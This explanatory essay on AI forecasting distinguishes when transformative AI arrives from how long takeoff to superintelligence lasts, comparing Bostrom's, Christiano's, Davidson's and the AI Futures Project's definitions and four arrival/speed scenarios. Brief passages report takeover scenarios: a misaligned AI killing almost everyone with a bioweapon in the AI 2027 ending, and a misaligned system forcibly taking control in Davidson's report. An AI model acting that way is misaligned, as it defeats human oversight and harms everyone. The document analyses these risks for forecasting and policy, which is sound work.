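# AI timelines and AI takeoff speed: two separate quantities in forecasts of transformative AI

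## What a timeline and a takeoff speed measure

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some named level of ability. A takeoff speed is a forecast of how long AI will then take to reach a much higher level. These levels are usually those of systems that do not exist yet, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost all the cognitive work a human can, or superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at virtually all of it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes timelines and takeoff as related but distinct, with timelines concerning when transformative AI might arrive and takeoff concerning what happens afterwards. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

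A timeline is short or long depending on how early or late the date is, and a takeoff is fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. The word "speed" is slightly misleading, because forecasters usually quote a number of months or years rather than a rate.

### The notation

Let A be the start milestone and T(A) the calendar date on which it happens. Let B be the end milestone and T(B) its date. The length of the takeoff, D, is then

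D = T(B) − T(A)

The timeline is T(A), the date of the starting milestone A. The takeoff speed is measured by D, the time from A to the end milestone B. The date of the end milestone is T(B) = T(A) + D, so it depends on both the timeline and the takeoff speed.

Two forecasters can therefore agree on the date of superintelligence but disagree about when AGI will arrive and how long takeoff will last. Suppose both expect superintelligence in 2034 and measure takeoff from AGI. One expects AGI in 2033 and a one-year takeoff, while the other expects AGI in 2028 and a six-year takeoff. The first forecaster expects that AGI will not yet exist in 2031, while the second expects it to have existed for three years by then. The 2034 date alone does not distinguish these forecasts.

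Evidence about when AGI arrives would also end the agreement. If AGI arrives in 2028, the forecaster with the six-year takeoff still expects superintelligence in 2034. The forecaster with the one-year takeoff was wrong about AGI by five years and, if she keeps her estimate of D, must now expect superintelligence in 2029. If 2030 ends without AGI, she has no reason to change her forecast, but the forecaster with the six-year takeoff has to push superintelligence back to 2037 or later.

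These years are only illustrative. Real forecasts change quickly, so medians from even a year earlier are best treated as out of date. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on the pace of development at the AI company Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described how warnings about the next decade had become warnings about the next few years, although many of their premises remain contested.

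D, the length of the takeoff, may also have no finite value. Some people expect AGI, or something that companies will call AGI, but do not expect anything dramatically more capable to follow, so in their forecasts B never happens. Forecasters who want a number often assume that one or both milestones will occur.

### Medians, conditional and joint probabilities

Few forecasters are certain of a single date, so T(A) and D are better treated as ranges of possible values with probabilities attached. The true value is as likely to fall below the median as above it. A conditional probability is the chance that one thing happens if another does, such as the chance that takeoff lasts under a year if AGI arrives by 2030. A joint probability is the chance that both things happen, such as the chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and takeoff lasts under a year.

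Actual figures show why the distinctions matter. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that uses as its start milestone the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, put the 10th percentile for that milestone in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. He separately gave a 30% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three. His median takeoff was therefore somewhere between one and three years. (The project has since brought its dates forward, so these numbers serve only as an example.)

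Those two sets of figures do not determine the chance that an Automated Coder arrives before mid-2032 and is followed by a takeoff of under a year. If arrival date and takeoff length are independent, the chance is half of 30%, or 15%. It is 30% if all the takeoffs of under a year follow arrivals before mid-2032, and zero if they all follow later ones. Calculating it requires either a joint forecast or a forecast of takeoff length conditional on arrival date, combined with the arrival forecast.

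The formula for T(B) does not generally hold for medians, so adding a published median takeoff to a published median arrival date can give a date that is wrong by years. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2040, and the takeoff is equally likely to last 1, 2 or 12 years whatever the arrival date. The median arrival is 2030 and the median takeoff is two years, which add up to 2032. But the nine equally likely sums of arrival date and takeoff length run from 2029 to 2052, and their median is 2040.

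### Four definitions of takeoff

The choice of A and B varies widely in the literature, but four definitions account for much of the discussion. They come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), and the AI Futures Project.

| Definition | Start milestone A | End milestone B | Yardstick |
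|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence | Capability |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling of world output | The first one-year doubling of world output | Economic output |
| Davidson | AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could automate 100% of them | Capability |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Superintelligence (ASI) | Capability |

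Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, his model sets the rate of change in a system's intelligence equal to "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). D, the time from A to B, is therefore the sum of recalcitrance divided by optimization power over every small step in intelligence between them. Because that sum doesn't include a calendar date, the date of A can affect D only by changing how much effort is available or how hard the remaining steps are. Forecasters disagree about the size of that effect.

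Writers don't use Bostrom's labels consistently. A two-year takeoff is moderate in his scheme but slow in CeSIA's, which describes slow takeoff as improvement over "months or years", the same words Bostrom uses for moderate takeoff. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological change, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are also generally ambiguous.

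Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year and doubling in one year takes 100%, whereas the recent rate of roughly 3% doubles output in about 24 years. In a slow takeoff, then, the world sees four years of growth averaging about six times the present rate before it sees a year at more than thirty times. This yes-or-no test depends on the order of the doublings, though one can also derive a duration by counting from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling.

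Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures takeoff speed by dividing each doubling time of output by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one. Every doubling of world output since 1913 has had a ratio below 2, and the doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. No fast takeoff in this sense has happened in the last nine centuries, though there may have been one around the agricultural revolution.

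Davidson prefers to measure takeoff from when AI "could readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. Each task is weighted by its share of everything people earn from cognitive work, so an hour of a surgeon's thinking counts for more than an hour of a cashier's. AI could readily automate a task, even if nobody has deployed it yet, if the engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and feasible within a year for an organisation that made them a priority, and if there is enough computing power to run AI in place of all the humans who do the task.

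Davidson's interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, because an AI that could automate 100% of cognitive tasks is roughly human-level. A three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense is therefore compatible with a one-year takeoff in Bostrom's, since the second would follow the first. Together they would take four years, from AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to superintelligence. Davidson treats the step from AGI to superintelligence as a separate interval, and guesses that it would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

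The AI Futures Project starts from a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, because it is interested in AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete as well. A later milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI), whose lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder has no fixed place on Davidson's scale, because it concerns coding at one company and the scale covers tasks across the whole economy.

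People who share this vocabulary still divide the path at different milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses "timelines" for the time to either an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, and "takeoff" only for what comes after the researcher. The AI Futures Project therefore counts the months or years between the coder and the researcher as takeoff, while METR can count them as part of the timeline. Definitions of the end milestone also differ. When Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gave a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, he meant an AI that could fully automate AI research or perhaps do all digital tasks. The AI Futures Project places its ASI beyond both.

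### Length and shape

"Takeoff" can refer to how long it takes to get from one level of AI capability to a higher one, or to how gradually the change happens. In a gradual takeoff, large effects or intermediate capabilities appear well before the top level, while in a sudden takeoff they appear nearly all at once. CeSIA treats speed and continuity as separate properties and suggests thinking of continuity as a measure of surprise, though it concedes that people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably.

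A takeoff can last only months without any sudden jump in progress. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to train as an AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Growth speeds up over time in Davidson's model, but if we assume for simplicity that the effective compute in the largest training runs grows by a constant factor g every year, closing that gap takes log(10,000) / log(g) years. Davidson thought that g would probably exceed 5 during this period and could reach 100. The takeoff lasts 5.7 years if g is 5, and two years if g is 100. He also considered a much smaller gap, of about tenfold, based on the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. If g is 100, AI would cross that gap in six months.

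A takeoff that lasts many years can also consist mostly of sudden jumps. For example, AI could reach the start milestone in 2030 and then stall until 2037, when an unexpected training method sharply improves it. A second such discovery could bring it to superintelligence in 2045. This takeoff would last fifteen years, even though nearly all the progress came in two jumps that no one could have predicted from earlier trends.

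Christiano's test is best read as a test of the takeoff's shape, so "gradual" is a better word than "slow" for what he has in mind. His essay contrasts a breakthrough within a small group, which he calls fast takeoff, with a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm, which he calls slow. If world output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and doubled again in the following year, he would call the takeoff slow. Few people living through those five years would find them slow, and Bostrom would have called the takeoff moderate.

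### Capabilities and effects on the world

Davidson's report also separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how long AI takes to go from a significant effect on the world to a transformative one. For the economy, Davidson suggests that "significant" could mean adding about $5 trillion a year to world output, and "transformative" could mean something like a tenfold rise in the growth rate. He also measures impact takeoff by how long world growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 20%.

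Either the capabilities takeoff or the impact takeoff can be the faster one. AI might become able to do every cognitive task within a couple of years while regulation, caution and ordinary delays in adoption hold back its use for decades. The impact takeoff could instead be much faster if rules keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, forcibly takes control. Davidson weakly expected impact to lag if developers succeed in aligning AGI, with AI taking about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and about ten years to go from being deployed in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%.

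The blogger Scott Alexander also separates ability from use. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time from when AI could do 90% of those jobs to when it does at least half of them, and gives even odds that it lasts less than ten years. In the notation above, this gap is a D whose start milestone is an ability and whose end milestone is a fact about the labour market. The gap does not measure when superintelligence arrives, which could happen before the gap closes or long after.

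The choice of measure can change the apparent shape of a takeoff as well as its length. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in an essay for Planned Obsolescence that progress in physical technology is a more informative measure than the vague terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. On the classic fast-takeoff view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly improves. Then, within months or even days, AI produces inventions that would have taken humans centuries. Cotra points out that a graph of AI capabilities over the same period would climb steeply but smoothly. The takeoff would therefore seem gradual to people inside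 the AI companies but sudden to nearly everyone else.

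## The four combinations of arrival date and takeoff speed

AGI can arrive early or late, and the takeoff that follows can be fast or slow, which gives four combinations. Here an arrival is early if AGI exists before 2035, and a takeoff is fast if AI gets from AGI to superintelligence in under two years. Both cut-offs are conventions. For example, the 2035 cut-off groups a forecast of AGI in 2034 with a forecast of AGI next year, even though 2034 is closer to 2036.

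Most forecasters also spread their probabilities over all four combinations. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland put his median for AGI at about 2034 or 2035 and his median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence at two years, which is almost exactly where the four combinations meet. He gave a takeoff of ten years or more about a one-in-five chance. Forecasters measure from different milestones, so the figures below keep each forecaster's own.

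### Early and fast

People who expect an early arrival and a fast takeoff usually think that AI will learn to do AI research before it can do most other jobs, and will then speed up its own improvement. The best-known version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. *AI 2027* tracks the company's pace with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that, with AI's help, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in three weeks without it. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress.

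| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 codes well but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, better, faster and cheaper than the best human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses the best humans at every AI research task | 25 |
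| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed | 50 |

OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027, nine months after it has the superhuman coder. In March the company runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, but its algorithmic progress only speeds up fourfold. This is because experiments still need computing power, and extra coders help less and less.

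To estimate each step, Kokotajlo and colleagues asked how long it would take if only humans worked on the software, and then sped it up. They thought humans would need about 3.5 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They assumed that the multiplier would rise exponentially from 5 to 25 on the way. If p is the fraction of the gap already crossed, the multiplier is 5 × 5^p, and the time needed is

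3.5 × ∫₀¹ dp / (5 × 5^p) = 3.5 × 0.8 / (5 ln 5) ≈ 0.35 years

or about four months. With a constant multiplier of 5 the same step would take more than eight months, so the acceleration during the step halves its length.

The early date comes from a separate calculation, based on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. The calculation starts at 30 minutes and assumes that a superhuman coder must be able to complete tasks that take a person slightly more than a year. A working year of 2,000 hours is 4,000 times 30 minutes, or about 12 doublings. At the initial pace of one doubling every four months, 12 doublings take four years. The calculation also assumes that each doubling is 15% easier than the one before. If "easier" means 15% quicker, the 12 doublings take only 23 months. Lifland told AXRP that the doublings must speed up eventually, because an AI that beats people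 at tasks of every length has no finite limit on the length of task it can complete, but he conceded that it is very hard to say how sharply they will speed up.

Very few people outside OpenBrain follow these events as they happen. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain announces AGI in July, when it releases a cheaper version of Agent-3, and by August the White House is drawing up plans for attacks on Chinese data centres. After a leaked memo reveals signs that the newest AI is misaligned, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, AI-run factories build robots that build more robots in 2028, and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, and humans stay in control of the AI.

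AI 2027 does not claim confidence in the year 2027. Its authors' median forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, though most thought 2027 or 2028 the most likely year. AI 2027 also says that the progress it assigns to 2027 could happen up to about five times slower or faster. At five times slower, that progress would take five years, which counts as a slow takeoff under the two-year cut-off.

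The strongest argument for this combination doesn't depend on their dates. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper point out that a company whose AI can fully replace its staff can multiply its workforce 100,000 times by copying the AI. Even if most of that labour is wasted waiting for experiments, they think that workforce could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

Preparing for an early and fast takeoff mostly means relying on what already exists. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that, for early arrival in general, detailed plans that use current techniques are worth most if little time is left. If takeoff is also fast, nobody can count on learning much along the way. Lifland and his co-authors tried to write an ending in which the world slows down for longer than two or three months, but couldn't find one whose politics seemed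 realistic. Any agreement on when to stop would therefore have to be in place before AI takes over the research. The companies that matter in this scenario need enormous data centres, so governments know where to find them, which makes preparation easier.

### Early and slow

Someone can expect AGI to arrive early without expecting a fast takeoff. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, quotes a very early forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. *Broad Timelines* treats this as a claim about the date, which by itself does not imply how long takeoff would last.

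Cotra thinks many people who aren't worried about AI risk now expect AGI to arrive early but take off very slowly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she writes that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI might be 20 years away or more than a century. Today even relative sceptics often expect it within five or ten years, but they don't expect AI to transform the physical world soon. Cotra offers this as a suspicion about the people she disagrees with, and she has no survey to support it.

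Part of the gap may come from definitions. Cotra says people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely than others to have a milder version of it in mind, which makes their takeoffs look longer. Suppose two people both expect superintelligence in 2036 and agree on everything that will happen before then. If one calls a 2027 system AGI and the other waits for a stricter standard that AI meets in 2035, the first person's takeoff lasts nine years and the second person's lasts one.

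She avoids the word by measuring how many years' worth of progress physical technology makes in each calendar year, where a year's worth is the average annual progress of the past 20 years or so. For comparison, she supposes that AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work from 2028.

On the fast view, AI improves itself through software alone, and centuries of physical progress then arrive almost at once. On the slow view, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but this requires machines to also take over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on. Physical technology therefore starts to speed up before AI can fully replace scientists, and the world becomes unrecognisable over a matter of years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect neither, and think AI will make research modestly faster or only keep it from slowing down.

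Some made-up numbers illustrate how much the last two views differ. If the rate starts at 2 years of progress per calendar year and doubles annually, five calendar years bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 years of progress. If AI makes research 20% faster and the rate then stays constant, five calendar years bring six years of progress.

The same rate determines how large a technological lead is. A country six months ahead has a lead of two years if the rate is 4, and of two centuries if the rate is 400. In a slow takeoff, a rival half a year behind still has comparable weapons. Cotra sees this rate as the source of disagreements about military dominance, extinction and whether to slow AI down.

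The best argument for expecting early AGI followed by a slow takeoff is that AI's abilities have often advanced faster than its use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Epoch AI's analysis of a 2025 forecasting survey, says models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. In the survey, 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, predicted AI's progress over 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion. Measured by revenue, at least, usefulness grew faster than even these forecasters expected. That counts against Patel's claim, although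 software revenue is little evidence of how fast batteries and spacecraft improve, which was Cotra's question.

In a world like this, AI might do nearly all the thinking in laboratories by 2030 while people still build the equipment and wait for results. Robots would take over more of the factories in the following years, and each year would bring visibly more change than the last. Governments would have time to see what AI does and to revise rules that don't work. Lifland told AXRP that slower takeoffs feel less pressing to him because people can deal with them later. Cotra's slow takeoff would leave less time to adapt than the term implies. She favours slowing AI down if that gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives.

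### Late and fast

Some people think that today's methods can't reach AGI and that a different kind of algorithm must be discovered first. They expect that this may take decades, but that there will already be abundant hardware to run the algorithm once it is found (the compute overhang). Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to the safety of future AI, defends this view in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise to superintelligence.

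Byrnes belongs here only in part. In June 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, and three quarters of that range lies after 2035. He is much firmer about the takeoff. He expects superintelligence at most two years after a point when the new approach still seems irrelevant to AGI, and possibly with no delay at all, because a single training run might produce the whole advance. AGI would arrive within that interval, so a takeoff measured from AGI would be even shorter.

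Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building one fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and ourselves, yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and computers. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which large language models (LLMs, the technology behind today's chatbots) lack. An AI that had this core would not need engineers to adapt it to each new job, just as people can learn to operate a new kind of robot without being bred for it.

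Byrnes expects that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will remain once the new approach does anything impressive, compared with the millions he finds in *AI 2027*. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. In terms of Bostrom's equation, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to become steadily harder to improve, but they expect the effort put into improving it to grow even faster. Byrnes expects AI to be easy to improve, so he predicts a fast takeoff even if AI contributes nothing to its own development.

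Is there a reason to think the idea will take until after 2035 to find? Scott Alexander doubts it in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which a wait that has already lasted s years will probably last about s more. His figures fit the formula

chance of a breakthrough within t years = t / (s + t)

LLMs and the transformer, the design behind them, appeared nine years before Alexander wrote. The rule therefore gives an equally important idea a 25% chance of appearing within three years and a 50% chance within nine, by 2035. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, so an advance of that size has a 36% chance by 2035. He thinks the true chances are higher because the field now has many more researchers. The rule is crude and assumes that one more idea would be enough, but it shows that "AGI needs a breakthrough" is weak grounds for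 predicting a late date. *A Bear Case* also expects known methods to fall short of AGI, but it gives no date.

A critic replying beneath Byrnes's essay also disputes the speed, arguing that people will first build weak, inefficient versions of the new AI, combine them with LLMs, and run them on large clusters. Such a system could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic adds that the core of an LLM is also simple enough for a 30-page guide, yet it took many years to develop. Chess and Go programs also took years to progress from the level of ordinary players to that of champions.

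Byrnes anticipated some of this. He says a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. The critic suggests computing power, since early versions might need 1,000 times as much as a brain and closing that gap would take a while. The critic's position seems better supported, because new technologies usually work badly at first and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare. His argument from the brain shows that an efficient algorithm exists, but the first version anyone finds may be far less efficient.

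If he is right, the years before takeoff will look ordinary. In 2040, for example, LLMs might be cheap and widely used, while a few researchers publish toy demonstrations of a different approach that hardly anyone has heard of. Superintelligence might then arrive by 2042. World output would not have doubled over any four-year period before then, so this would not be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

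Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the new AI, so rules for giant data centres would do little good here. He also has little hope of using the AI to help with safety research, since inventing superintelligence would by then be easier for any system good enough to help. He recommends working on safety techniques and testing procedures now, while the approach still looks irrelevant. He thinks a late date is no reason to wait, because people plan 25 years ahead for retirement and climate change. In this case, the last two of those years may bring no warning that anyone recognises.

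### Late and slow

Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, presents the opposing view that progress needs large amounts of computing power, data and money as well as clever research. Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home. He gave a 30% chance of this happening within ten years.

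Erdil started from revenue because he thought it tracks real-world usefulness better than test scores do. Remote-capable jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by his estimate, about $20 trillion worldwide. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, would reach $20 trillion. Assuming exponential growth, he got seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries. He chose a path in between, partly because the internet industry's revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has at most doubled twice since, after inflation.

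The answer depends heavily on whether revenue keeps doubling or grows in a straight line. Suppose Nvidia's revenue were $400 billion a year. Six annual doublings would take it past $20 trillion, while adding $80 billion a year would take about 245 years to reach that level. Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years, so one such year wouldn't refute him, but a long run of them would count against him. A commenter on the essay made the more basic objection that Nvidia's sales measure spending on AI, not what AI produces.

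Erdil also arrives at 20 years by a second calculation. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the human brain for the jobs that people are naturally good at, even though AI is far more efficient at arithmetic. Eight billion brains at 10^15 operations per second each come to about 10^25 operations per second. In 2024 all of Nvidia's data-centre chips had a combined capacity of about 4 × 10^21. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total reaches 10^26 in about 20 years.

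He doubts a fast takeoff because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Many of the best algorithmic improvements only work at large scale, so a million automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful things to try. He also thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to automate research first. He called these arguments "not very strong" and gave a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

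Calling Erdil's takeoff slow needs a qualification. He expects growth to become explosive once AI has automated most of the economy, because the economy can then produce chips, data and research together. He more or less rules out an explosion before that. He doesn't say how long it would take to get from full remote-work automation to superintelligence, and if it took less than two years, the cut-offs would put his forecast in late and fast. Epoch AI notes that he and Lifland mostly agree about how quickly benchmark scores will rise but disagree about how much a high score means.

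Adoption could also be the bottleneck. Byrnes says that economists, and others who see AI as a normal technology, believe people must do a lot of development work to fit AI into each new use, such as an industry's design process. If so, a better model doesn't spread through the economy by itself, and every industry has to repeat the work. This argument is only about speed, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI by 2030, which would be an early and slow forecast. Erdil's example of someone with a late date is the economist William Nordhaus, who thinks AI might need more than 100 years to surpass people.

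For most of the 2030s, the AI industry would be large and growing, and fewer and fewer office jobs would still need people. Full automation of remote work might come in the mid-2040s, and the fastest growth only after that. This schedule makes slow projects worthwhile. Forethought mentions supporting candidates for junior political offices, who could hold senior ones by 2035 or 2045, and building up AI safety research in China. Mathematical research programmes that need decades of continuous work could also finish in time. These projects depend mainly on the late date, so they also make sense in a late and fast world, provided they finish before the takeoff begins.

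### Where no takeoff fits

A two-by-two table has no cell for people who expect no takeoff, so they tend to end up under "slow", alongside people who expect almost the opposite. Cotra's slow view is that the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated. The sceptics she describes in Planned Obsolescence think AGI may let the richest economies keep growing at 2% a year for a little longer, or perhaps raise growth by half a percentage point. At 2.5% a year, output takes 28 years to double.

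A complete table needs "none" as a takeoff speed and "never" as an arrival date, which gives seven outcomes. Six combine early or late AGI with fast, slow or no takeoff. In the seventh, AGI never arrives, so there is no takeoff to measure. The sceptics in Cotra's essay mostly belong under early arrival and no takeoff, so asking them for an AGI date reveals little about what they expect.

It can also be hard at first to tell a fast takeoff from no takeoff. If physical technology were still improving at its old pace a few months after AI had automated science, that would fit both the sceptics' view and the view that software is improving itself unseen. It would count against Cotra's slow takeoff, in which the physical changes begin earlier.

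### Dividing effort between the combinations

Most people can't prepare for only one outcome. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* proposes weighing each arrival date by how likely it is and how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived then (its "leverage"). The same method works for the four combinations. Someone who gives early arrival with fast takeoff a 20% chance, and late arrival with slow takeoff a 40% chance, should still work on the first if an hour of work would do more than twice as much good in that case as in the second.

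The value of different kinds of work depends on takeoff speed as well as arrival date. Work that can be ready soon is more useful if the date is early. Institutions that can learn from what they see are more useful if takeoff is slow, and a slow takeoff also lets people postpone some of the work until they know more about the systems. A fast takeoff removes that option whether it starts in 2028 or 2045, so the safety work that Byrnes wants done for a late arrival has to be finished before takeoff begins, just as it does for people who expect an early arrival.

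## How the two come to be confused

A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff may also expect AGI next year, but many people who hear "slow takeoff" assume she thinks powerful AI is a long way off. The wording causes only part of this confusion. People also change what they mean by AGI without noticing, use definitions of takeoff that depend on the date, and compare forecasts of different things as if they were forecasts of the same thing.

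### What "slow" sounds like

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalls that for a long time he took "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes longer in calendar time. Christiano, whom he credits with popularising the term, meant a smooth one. Christiano also expected transformative AI to arrive later, which made the two ideas easy to confuse.

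Raemon objects that calling a smooth takeoff "slow" may be backwards. He weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be the quicker kind, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout. He thinks the word has already wasted a lot of time in arguments on LessWrong, and he expects worse as policymakers begin to hear it. Suppose a minister hears one forecast of AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2034, and another of AGI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2041. The first describes the slower takeoff, but it puts superintelligence six years before the second puts AGI. A minister who thinks "fast" sounds urgent might prioritize the second forecast, even though it leaves more time to prepare.

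Raemon himself makes a version of the same mistake when he equates a takeoff that takes longer in calendar time with what people now call long timelines. A takeoff can last a long time without starting late. "Slow" can therefore mean that takeoff starts late, lasts a long time, or is smooth. Christiano meant smooth, many listeners take it to mean late, and the ordinary meaning is closest to lasting a long time.

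Raemon would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". He would also accept "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history in the field and avoid the risk of mishearing "sharp" as "short". His only objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" is that they have too many syllables for people to keep using them. A commenter on his post suggests describing a takeoff as rapid or gradual and its onset as soon or late, so that the date has its own terms.

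Other people defend the existing terms. They say "fast" describes how steeply a curve rises, not when the rise begins. Someone who flies from Los Angeles to New York on Friday travels faster than someone who sets off by car on Monday, even if the driver gets there first. The objection is that if a friend asks how soon you can be in New York, it would be very confusing to answer that the fastest flight arrives at five and the slowest at two. One defender answered that speed matters to someone carrying an ice-cream cake, and that takeoff is more like that case. He conceded, though, that people already discussing how soon AI will arrive will hear "fast" as "soon".

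The defenders are right about what the word means, and the cake is a good comparison, since a short takeoff leaves people little time to react no matter when it starts. But people usually discuss takeoff alongside when AI will arrive, and one defender conceded that the word misleads there. New words would help only partly. "Smooth" and "sharp" describe the shape of a takeoff, so forecasters would still need words for its length, and many would go back to "slow" and "fast". "Rapid" and "gradual" are not opposites, because a takeoff that climbs steadily from AGI to superintelligence in eight months is both.

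People also attach attitudes to the words. The person who suggested "rapid" and "gradual" had seen slow takeoff as a reason for optimism, because people would have time to fix problems as AI gradually became more powerful. That is reasonable if "slow" means that the takeoff lasts for years, but it doesn't follow if "slow" only means that the takeoff is smooth.

### The same forecast with different milestones

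Clearer wording wouldn't help two people who measure from different events. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra complains that people often water down the term AGI. An easier definition shortens the timeline and lengthens the takeoff without changing what anyone expects to happen. A survey in which everyone used their own definition could therefore find that people who forecast earlier arrival also forecast slower takeoff, even if the respondents agreed about every future event.

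Davidson's probabilities show how much a single person's forecast can depend on the choice of milestone. In 2023 he gave two sets of figures for the step from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, one for tasks across the whole economy and one for tasks in AI research and development (R&D). Both assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Length of takeoff | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
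| Under 3 months | about 10% | no figure |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

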